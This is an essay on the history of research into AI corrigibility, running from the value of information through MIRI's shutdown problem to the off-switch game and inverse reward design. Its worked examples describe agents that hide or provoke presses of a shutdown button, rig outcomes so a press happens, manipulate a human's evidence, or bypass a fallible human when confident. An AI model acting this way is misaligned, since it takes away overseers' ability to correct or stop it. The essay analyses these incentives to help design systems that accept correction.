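The general reason to ask was a standard result long before either side used it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), showed how to calculate what a sample is worth before paying for it. The statistician I. J. Good, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), proved that free evidence never has negative expected value for someone who maximises expected utility. If U(a) is the utility of action a, and x is what the evidence turns out to be, then

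max over a of E[U(a)] ≤ E[ max over a of E[U(a) | x] ].

The left side is the highest expected value the agent can get by choosing without the evidence. The right side is the expected value if the agent sees x before choosing the best action, averaged over the possible values of x. The right side cannot be smaller, because the agent could ignore x and do what it would have done without it. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever x is. For the vacuum robot they are 6 and 8, so an answer from the owner raises the expected value by 2 if asking doesn't itself lower it.

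The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that the agent updates correctly, and that getting the evidence changes nothing else. But it doesn't matter why U is uncertain. Statisticians usually had in mind a fact about the world, such as how many items in a batch were defective, but the proof is the same if the unknown fact is what somebody wants. *The Off-Switch Game* calls its main argument "exactly analogous" to this theorem and cites no source for it, presumably because its readers would know the theorem.

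Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot had already applied this kind of reasoning to preferences in *Adaptive Utility* (1979). They dropped the usual assumption that people know their own utility functions. In their model, a person has a probability distribution over her utility function and learns about it by experiencing the results of her choices. In an invented example, a diner's usual dish is worth 5 to her, while a new dish has an even chance of being worth 8 or 0. The new dish's expected value is 4, so she should not order it if this is her last visit. If she will come twice, trying the new dish first and then ordering whichever she prefers has an expected value of 4 + (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = 10.5, compared with 10 for having the usual dish twice.

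By 1979 there was a model in which an agent that could still learn needed more than the mean to choose well. But the diner in that model is learning about her own preferences, so she has no one else to defer to.

Researchers on preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants by asking them questions, studied machines that are uncertain about the preferences of the person they work for. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr described a program that starts from a distribution over users' utility functions. It asks the question whose answer has the highest expected value, and stops when further questions would not improve its recommendation enough to justify asking them. One of their applications was prenatal testing, where patients differ greatly in how they feel about the possible outcomes.

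Craig Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) made the user's utility function the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent cannot see the full state of the world, so it acts on a probability distribution over possible states. At each step, Boutilier's program chooses between asking another question, which carries a penalty, and making a decision for the user.

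These programs already included uncertainty about values and a reason to consult people. By 2002, academic researchers had gone beyond the inverse reinforcement learning of 1998 in this respect, well before the 2016 assistance game, though their programs mostly asked questions and gave advice.

### The hidden-goal assistant

Other researchers built machines that help with physical or computer tasks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Fernie, Mihailidis and colleagues, 2005) used a POMDP to model help with handwashing, and professional caregivers judged the resulting policies useful.

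The nearest precursor of the assistance game appeared in January 2007. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, published it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Hyderabad, the same conference at which Ramachandran and Amir published their prior over rewards. (An undated version by Fern and colleagues has nearly the same abstract and may be slightly older.) Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) expanded the work into a journal article under the same title, which they submitted in October 2013. The article calls the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Its parts are:

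- a set of world states S and a finite set of goals G that the user might have;
- a set of actions for the user and another for the assistant, which usually includes doing nothing;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a reward function, which depends on the state, the goal and the action;
- the user's policy π, which gives the probability of each user action for each state and goal;
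- initial probability distributions over states and over goals.

At the start of an episode, the user has a goal that the assistant cannot see. The two take turns to act, and the assistant observes the state of the world and everything the user does. It tries to maximise the expected total reward, measured from the user's point of view because the two share the same objective. Fern and colleagues allow the goal to affect the reward function in any way, so the set of goals G can represent any finite list of reward functions, not just destinations or finished tasks.

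When the user takes action a in state s, the assistant updates the probability of each goal g by Bayes' rule, using π(a | s, g) as the likelihood. For example, after the user opens the folder "Work", the assistant might offer a shortcut to the budget.

Finding the best policy for such an assistant is very hard in general, even if actions have no random effects. Fern and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which the assistant makes an offer before each of the user's actions, and the user accepts any offer that suits the goal. Their assistant makes the offer most likely to suit the goal, given the remaining goals. A refusal rules out the goals that offer would have suited, and what the user does instead narrows the rest. Together, these remove at least half of the remaining probability, so if all goals start out equally likely, the number of refusals cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm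 of the number of goals. With 1,000 folders, the assistant makes fewer than ten wrong offers.

The assistant in this model treats a refusal as a correction and learns from it. But Fern and colleagues designed the simpler version so that the assistant's actions can never leave the user worse off than having no assistant. In the experiments where people played a computer game, players lost nothing when the assistant opened the wrong door. The assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two games and a folder-navigation task. In the folder task, the general method compared favourably with a hand-coded program.

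Two other choices kept Fern and colleagues from seeing what the model could do. They noted that an assistant could ask questions, but left questions out of their experiments and mostly avoided reasoning about how to gather information, because it took too much computation. They thought users would usually reveal their goals quickly just by acting. They also treated the user as part of the environment, with a fixed policy, so the user can't teach the assistant by adapting to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this as the main difference from their own game, and otherwise regard the hidden-goal model as a special case of it.

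### What was available by 2013

Nearly all the mathematics of uncertain goals existed before 2014. Researchers had priors over rewards, a formula for learning from imperfect people, a proof that information is worth having, and an assistant that maximises someone else's unknown reward. They lacked a game in which the human also chooses a policy with the machine's learning in mind, though game theorists had the general tools to define one.

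None of the works described here argues that reward uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction or to let people switch it off, though the hidden-goal model could have supported that argument. Suppose the assistant in that model can either act at once or announce its plan and wait, with the user free to block it. In the vacuum robot example, acting at once is worth 6. If an owner who wanted dirt collected would block the plan 5% of the time, and an owner who wanted a clean floor would block it 90% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 7.4, so the assistant should leave the owner able to stop it. Fern and colleagues had published everything this calculation uses by 2013, except the choice to wait.

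Researchers working on unknown preferences probably had no reason to ask whether a machine would accept correction, since a user could close a misbehaving folder assistant and a patient could ignore a program's advice. The question becomes a research problem only for someone who imagines a machine able to refuse, and Yudkowsky had started from that possibility in 2001. The idea could also have come from Alan Turing, who wondered in a 1951 radio talk whether "turning off the power at strategic moments" would keep thinking machines subservient.

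## Value learning and corrigibility papers from the Friendly AI community, 2008 to 2015

A researcher who became curious in 2014 about machines that refuse correction would probably have started with newer, shorter texts than *Creating Friendly AI*. Some of these appeared in conference proceedings and used the standard vocabulary of utility functions.

### Self-protection as a means to other goals

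In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He expected such an AI to try to improve itself, express its goals as a utility function, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win chess games can't win any while it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. It would have the same reason if its goal were to cure diseases.

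Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001, using the example of an AI that defends three fixed supergoals. Omohundro's version was broader because it covered self-protection and resources as well as goals. The drives he described explain why correcting an AI is difficult, so his paper could have persuaded someone at Berkeley that there was a problem. But it does not propose making the AI's goals uncertain as a solution.

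### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the solution a formula. *Value learning*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes how he first rejected ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises rewards may find ways to earn them that its designers did not want. He proposed instead an agent comparable to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and weights each by its probability. Dewey's agent does the same with utility functions. In slightly simplified notation, it takes the action a with the highest value of

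Σₕ P₁(h | a) · Σ_U U(h) · P₂(U | h).

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. P₁ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, and U(h) is how good the history is according to utility function U. P₂ is the probability that U is the right utility function, given h.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gardening robot has two candidate utility functions. Its owner wants vegetables with probability 0.6 and flowers with probability 0.4. Planting the right thing is worth 10 and planting the wrong thing is worth 0, so planting vegetables at once is worth 6. The robot can also wait to see which seeds the owner buys. The delay reduces the value of the right plants to 9, and owners buy the seeds they want 90% of the time. Waiting leads to two kinds of history:

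- The owner buys vegetable seeds, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The probability that the owner wants vegetables is then 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93, and planting them is worth 9 × 0.93 ≈ 8.4.
- The owner buys flower seeds, with probability 0.42. The probability that the owner wants flowers is then 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86, and planting them is worth 9 × 0.86 ≈ 7.7.

Waiting is therefore worth 0.58 × 8.4 + 0.42 × 7.7 ≈ 8.1, and the robot waits. This is because the formula, unlike Ramachandran and Amir's averaged reward, evaluates each history using the probabilities the robot will have at the end of it.

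The result then depends on P₂, whose origin the formula leaves unspecified. Suppose the robot can hide the flower seeds, so that the owner has to buy vegetable seeds. If P₂ follows Bayes' rule, the purchase gives no evidence of what the owner wants, and planting vegetables is worth only 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. But a designer might have written P₂ as a fixed rule that any purchase of vegetable seeds means the owner wants vegetables with probability 0.93. The robot then hides the seeds, because doing so guarantees it 8.4, compared with 8.1 for waiting honestly. This is the distinction Yudkowsky had drawn earlier between probabilities and mere strengths, although the formula labels the numbers as probabilities in both cases.

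Dewey's formula comes close to the robot's half of an assistance game, but it lacks a model of how people's choices depend on what they want, which IRL had offered since 2007. It also lacks a human who chooses a policy, since the owner in the example is just part of the environment.

Dewey cites Omohundro's paper, the textbook by Russell and Norvig, and a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, but not *Creating Friendly AI*. Later writers in the same community often traced the idea back only as far as Dewey. *Value learning* credits him with suggesting it in 2011, and Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) cites him for suggesting that an agent could learn moral facts from data as it learns other facts. So someone could have taken the idea from this community in good faith without encountering the 2001 version.

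### Value learning in *Superintelligence*

The most widely read of these texts was *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom asks how programmers could give an AI a human value such as happiness. Nobody can write out a value for every possible state of the world, and programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. Timing is also a problem, because an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent the value, while a superintelligent one may be able to stop anybody from changing its existing values.

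Bostrom considers several ways to give a machine values before he reaches value learning. An evolutionary search might produce a design that meets the formal test but not the intention behind it, and might create a great deal of suffering in the process. A reinforcement learner improves its estimates of what leads to reward, but its final goal stays the same, and the best way for it to get reward may be to seize control of the reward signal. People acquire values through inherited mechanisms that engineers would find hard to copy.

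Bostrom illustrates value learning with an agent whose final goal is to realise the values described on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the agent has a reason to improve its beliefs about what the paper says. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their robot the same way two years later. The 1998 work on inverse reinforcement learning lacked this idea, so if the Berkeley researchers got it from something in print, Bostrom's chapter is a strong candidate.

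Bostrom also credited Yudkowsky. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the possible answers to what should be on the paper. One of them, on pages 197 and 198, is "Yudkowsky's proposal", a brief version of external reference semantics in which the AI values some property F that people talk about and treats their words as being about F. Paul Christiano's candidate is what a simulated person would report as his values after a great deal of computation, and Bostrom's is whatever an AI elsewhere in the universe values. In each case the agent can have a probability distribution over possible worlds, and over the correct values in each world, and choose the action with the highest expected value. This is Dewey's calculation with worlds in place of histories.

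A reader could therefore learn the core of the 2001 design from a couple of pages of a well-known book. The text also circulated before publication. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which records a discussion that October, one speaker mentions starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft, with some participants from MIRI's workshops.

But Bostrom's agent still has no human partner who acts with its learning in mind. Even sympathetic readers disputed whether people's words serve the agent as evidence. Like the 2001 text, *Superintelligence 21* defends the idea by arguing that the AI gains nothing by tricking its owner into saying "friendly". One commenter replied that the machine has only the label, so forcing the supervisor to say "friendly" is a valid generalisation from the training data. As in 2001, the defence works only if the AI has correct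 beliefs about cause and effect.

### What MIRI took from inverse reinforcement learning

The Friendly AI community also drew on mainstream AI research. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares cites Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and discusses what using IRL for safety would require. MIRI released the report as the last of six that set out its research agenda.

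Soares gives the example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and might steal resources or kidnap people to do it. Understanding what its makers intended would not by itself prevent this. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. To explain why incomplete goals go wrong, Soares quotes Russell, who had written on the website Edge in November 2014 that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones it ignores to extreme values. MIRI was therefore citing Russell's public writing about the danger by the end of 2014.

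Soares first considers training a system on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. The labels may leave out something too obvious to mention, so he wants the system to notice ambiguities and ask about them. This is hard because the system doesn't know which ambiguities matter. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and ask whether happy-looking humans need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

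A system with a good model of people could guess which question matters. Soares calls this a "do what I mean" architecture and says that Ng and Russell's IRL can be viewed as one, because the agent identifies another agent's reward function and maximises it. This reading is generous, since Ng and Russell's algorithms only infer the reward. But it shows that a MIRI researcher could see IRL as part of a machine that serves people a year before the Berkeley game.

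He also gives an example of why existing IRL falls short. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. If the operator believes the report, he may prefer what he observes in the second case, although the truth would horrify him. The example is a good argument against defining preferences over observations, but less clearly one against Ng and Russell, who define rewards over states of the world. Their demonstrator can see the state, though, so their model cannot represent someone who has been deceived.

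The system might also change the operator's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to affect the operator would not solve this, because every question it asks affects the operator somehow. Soares thought the whole approach was critical in the long run but hard to make immediate progress on, and suggested that more work on inverse reinforcement learning might be a good start.

He also mentions toy models by Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon in which an agent is uncertain which utility function is true, and says the problems they raise resemble those of combining votes. One problem is that multiplying a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged but can change what the agent does. The gardening robot would then value flowers at 0.4 × 100 = 40 and vegetables at 6, so it would plant flowers without waiting for evidence. Any agent that averages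 over utility functions needs a way to put them on a common scale.

Soares relies on Bostrom throughout and cites neither Dewey nor *Creating Friendly AI*. He also cites none of the work on preference elicitation or the hidden-goal assistant, which were much closer to what he wanted than Ng and Russell's algorithms. He was not the only one to connect IRL with value learning. *Superintelligence 21* recommends IRL as a related topic and links to two examples, a quadcopter that infers what its teacher wants and a robot that infers a person's goal to help build a toy. If several people on the Friendly AI side could make this connection, it was presumably no harder to make at Berkeley, where some of the people who had developed IRL worked.

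### The shutdown problem

In the 2001 design, an AI would accept correction because it was uncertain about its goal. MIRI's later agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, separated the two subjects, with one section on designs that tolerate error and another on specifying values.

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong presented *Corrigibility*, the main paper on the subject, in January 2015 at a workshop of a large AI conference in Austin, Texas. They call an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too. They cite Omohundro, Bostrom and a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky for the general claim that agents protect their goals.

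They study a small version, the shutdown problem. The agent acts once, the programmers then press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may be wrong, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent

- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent the press;
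- has no incentive to cause it;
- builds only successors that also obey the button;
- otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Whether this works depends on how much utility the agent gets from shutting down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that normal operation gives it a utility of 10 and that the chance of a press is 50% if it does not interfere. It can hide the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or misbehave, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces its utility by 1.

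| | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | Utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Hide the button | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke people into pressing it | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent hides the button if shutdown is worth too little to it, and provokes people into pressing the button if shutdown is worth too much. Setting the value at exactly 10 would work in this example, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown.

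Utility indifference, in the last column, adjusts for this automatically. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong reference page, traces the idea to a technical report that Armstrong wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, and calls it the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S plus a correction f if somebody does. For each first action a,

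f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when it sees a press, because f is already fixed by then and only U_S depends on what it does next.

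### How utility indifference fails

The correction offsets the whole penalty for a failed shutdown, so the agent has no incentive to make sure that shutdown works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy machinery. Suppose that under U_N, machinery that stops when someone presses the button is worth 10, and machinery that ignores the button is worth 10.01 because its software is slightly quicker to write. If someone presses the button and the machinery does not stop, U_S is −1,000. The correction is then 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, which brings the agent's total back up to 10.01. The agent therefore writes the quicker software, and it would do so however small the saving and however terrible the result of a failed shutdown.

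The second failure comes from the phrase "no press" in the formula, which makes the agent behave as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 under U_N if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that could not reach the button might commit to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

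Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might repair the second failure, but found the first harder to fix. They added that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. They concluded that the shutdown problem had no known solution.

### The case against uncertain goals in *Corrigibility*

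Earlier in the paper, Soares and colleagues consider and reject uncertainty about the utility function as a solution. They write that such an agent might change its apparent preferences as it learned, but would resist correction of any mistake in the rule it uses to learn.

Their example, which they call overly simple, is an agent that must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent will readily investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will resist being turned off while it drugs everyone, because it counts the programmers as only a few dissatisfied people among billions.

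The agent in this example is uncertain which drug satisfies people but not whether satisfaction is the goal, so it can't treat a protest as evidence that the goal is wrong. An agent with a wider range of hypotheses about its goal could. But somebody has to choose that range and the rule for updating on it, and the same objection applies to any mistake in either choice. Yudkowsky had recognised this difficulty in 2001 and proposed an extra layer, causal validity semantics, to address it. The 2015 paper, which he co-wrote, mentions neither that proposal nor external reference semantics. It says that a system would ideally understand that it may be flawed, that nobody was close to formalising this, and that uncertainty about utility functions was "unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility". None of its eight references is on IRL or by Dewey.

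*Corrigibility* complicates the case for descent. It set out the shutdown problem in terms that any AI researcher could follow, but it dismissed the kind of uncertainty that the Berkeley group's model of an off switch relied on the next year. If the group took the problem from the paper, they went against its advice on the solution. They could still have got the idea of uncertainty from that dismissal, or from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection*, which he presented at the same conference and which describes an agent with a probability distribution over values. But neither paper uses such a distribution to give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone.

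## Assistance games, the off-switch game and inverse reward design

In the off-switch game, the Berkeley researchers gave a machine that is uncertain about its goals a reason to leave its off switch alone. The game is a simple case of a more general model, which they had already published as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Russell and others now call the general model an assistance game.

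### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human H and a robot R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants;
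- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- P₀(s, θ), a prior probability distribution over the first state and θ;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The first state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At every step they both see the current state, choose their actions and then see each other's choice. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, because both get more reward when the robot is better informed, though the definition requires neither.

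Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the game to fix two faults in plain IRL. The first is that a robot which learned a person's desire for coffee would try to get coffee for itself. The game avoids this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward.

The second fault was harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person pursues her own reward as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were watching. Somebody who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The robot can only watch, so it cannot ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad cup of coffee and learn from the reaction. In an assistance game the person can teach and the robot can ask and experiment, since both have actions and both gain from what the robot learns.

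### Why the robot's belief is enough

Cooperative games in which players have different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have to consider everything the others could have observed. In an assistance game, the human's only private information is θ, which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human then takes the action assigned to her own θ. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP, the kind of problem that Boutilier had used for preference elicitation. Its number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. Some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state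 and the robot's belief, meaning its probability distribution over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

The reduced problem can still be very large. With three human actions and ten possible θs, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step, each of which she can combine with any robot action. The result also describes how well the players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow her half of the agreement, and they leave coordination for later work.

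### Paperclips and staples

In their main example, a human takes one turn making office supplies, and then a robot takes one. Making p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The robot sees her make two staples, so its belief is now uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It will learn nothing more before the game ends, so Ramachandran and Amir's earlier result about averaging applies, and the robot acts as if θ were exactly 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 5/6 × 90 = 75, the even mix is worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

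The human does better if she takes the robot's response into account. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples whenever θ was below 0.5, and the robot would make 90 more. When θ is 0.49, her two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 on her own turn, but a robot that expects this kind of signal makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

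She should signal in this way if 1 + 50 is more than 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ), which is true when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, θ must also be below 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report these thresholds for the game's equilibrium. If she considered only her own turn, she would have no reason to choose the even mix unless θ were exactly 0.5.

The example proves that the best demonstration can differ from the expert behaviour that IRL assumes. Averaged over all values of θ, signalling raises the total reward only from 69 to about 69.3, so the example does not show that the difference matters much. Unlike the earlier models, it includes a human who plans around the robot's learning.

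### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested whether teaching helps in a larger problem. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random place and acts alone. The reward at each point is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and only the human knows the weights.

The robot infers the weights by a standard IRL method. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. A teaching demonstrator picks the path τ with the highest value of

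φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the list of features the path passes through, and φ(τ) · θ is the reward along the path. The list φ_θ contains the features that a robot with perfect knowledge of θ would be expected to collect. The second term penalises paths whose features differ from that list, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up for clarity. In the illustrated case, the teacher visits both high-reward areas, and the robot infers a much better map.

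The experimenters drew 500 sets of reward parameters for each condition and tested both kinds of demonstration on the same sets. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Teaching demonstrations led to lower regret than expert ones, and the inferred reward function was also closer to the true one on two other measures. In a further test, teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human was good but imperfect. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, and if it expects perfection, it cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that have the same best path.

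The robot in these tests ran ordinary IRL, which did not account for the possibility that the human was teaching it. The simulated human was given an exact model of how the robot learned. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a well-informed teacher has good reason to depart from expert behaviour, but it does not show whether real people would teach this way.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game cuts all this down to one decision. The robot has a possible action a, worth U_a to the human. The human knows U_a and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can

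- do a at once, which bypasses the human, for example by disabling the off switch;
- announce a and wait, so that the human can either let it go ahead or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write π(U_a) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

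Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if it is worth +10 and stops it if it is worth −20, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The gain from waiting is therefore Δ = 7 − 1 = 6, which equals the expected harm the human prevents, 0.3 × 20.

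Theorem 1 generalises this. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U_a could be either above or below zero. The robot need not think its action is probably bad. A rational human lets the robot act if the action is good for her and switches it off if the action is bad for her, so a robot that has the same goals loses nothing by leaving the choice to her.

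The human's choice has to depend on U_a. If the robot instead shut down at random half the time, as it might if lightning kept striking it, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, less than acting at once, so the robot would protect itself. But the human does not have to be a strategic player, because she moves last and her best choice depends only on U_a, not on what the robot believes. The result therefore needs little of the game theory in the 2016 model. It follows from the same sort of calculation as the one for the hidden-goal assistant that announces its plan and waits, newly applied to an off switch.

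### Human error and misplaced certainty

A robot that knows people make mistakes has to weigh the harm a person would prevent by stopping it against the good that person might block. Suppose, to simplify, that the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whatever the stakes. The table shows the value of each option in the example, depending on how confident the robot is that the action is worth +10 rather than −20.

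| Robot's confidence in +10 | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot with 70% confidence should defer to either human, and to anyone else who is right more than about 54% of the time. The robot with 99% confidence gains only 0.2 from a perfect human, and it should bypass anyone who is right less than about 98% of the time. The robot that is certain should bypass anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this generally: for a robot that is certain of U_a, waiting is a best option only if the human is perfectly rational.

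This is harmless if the certainty is justified, but if the action is worth −20, the confident robots do damage that the human would have prevented nine times out of ten. A robot with a faulty prior makes the same calculation as one whose certainty is justified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β)).

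The number β measures how irrational the human is. If β is 10, she allows an action worth +10 about 73% of the time and one worth −20 about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4 to the robot with 70% confidence, so it still defers. For a robot whose belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is the loss these interventions would cause if they were random. In the first term, π′ is how fast the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, so E[π′] measures how well her choices track what is good for her. Deference is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices track what is good for her. Their counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool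 alone. The car knows it should drive safely to the school, the toddler would not know what to do if something went wrong, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose. In a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what Bayes' rule supports. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, so they expected oversight to become harder to encourage as AI systems face more complex decisions.

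They also noted that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U_a. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. MIRI's later objection about fully updated deference expands on this weakness. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell listed as a theorem that the robot in this model is "provably beneficial". The proof covers a single decision and assumes that the human is suitably rational and the robot's prior is not badly wrong.

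### Inverse reward design

In the assistance game, the robot learns from what a person does, but designers usually write down a reward function instead. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat the written function as one more observation of what the designer wants, an approach known as IRD.

Their example is Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where possible and off the grass. She tests it on land that has only dirt and grass, but after she deploys it, it comes to lava. Her reward function contains no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that takes the function literally drives straight in.

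IRD starts from the assumption that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Write v for the weights Alice wrote, w for the weights she intended, and M for her test environment. Let φ_v be the average features the robot encounters in M if it follows v, such as the amount of grass it crosses. The likelihood of the written reward function is then

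P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w · φ_v).

The product w · φ_v is how good the robot's behaviour in M really is, by the intended weights. This time β is the robot's confidence in the designer, so a higher β means a more competent Alice. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ_v) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(β · w · φ_u) over every reward function u that Alice could have written. Without this division, the robot would favour any w that gives high scores to all behaviour.

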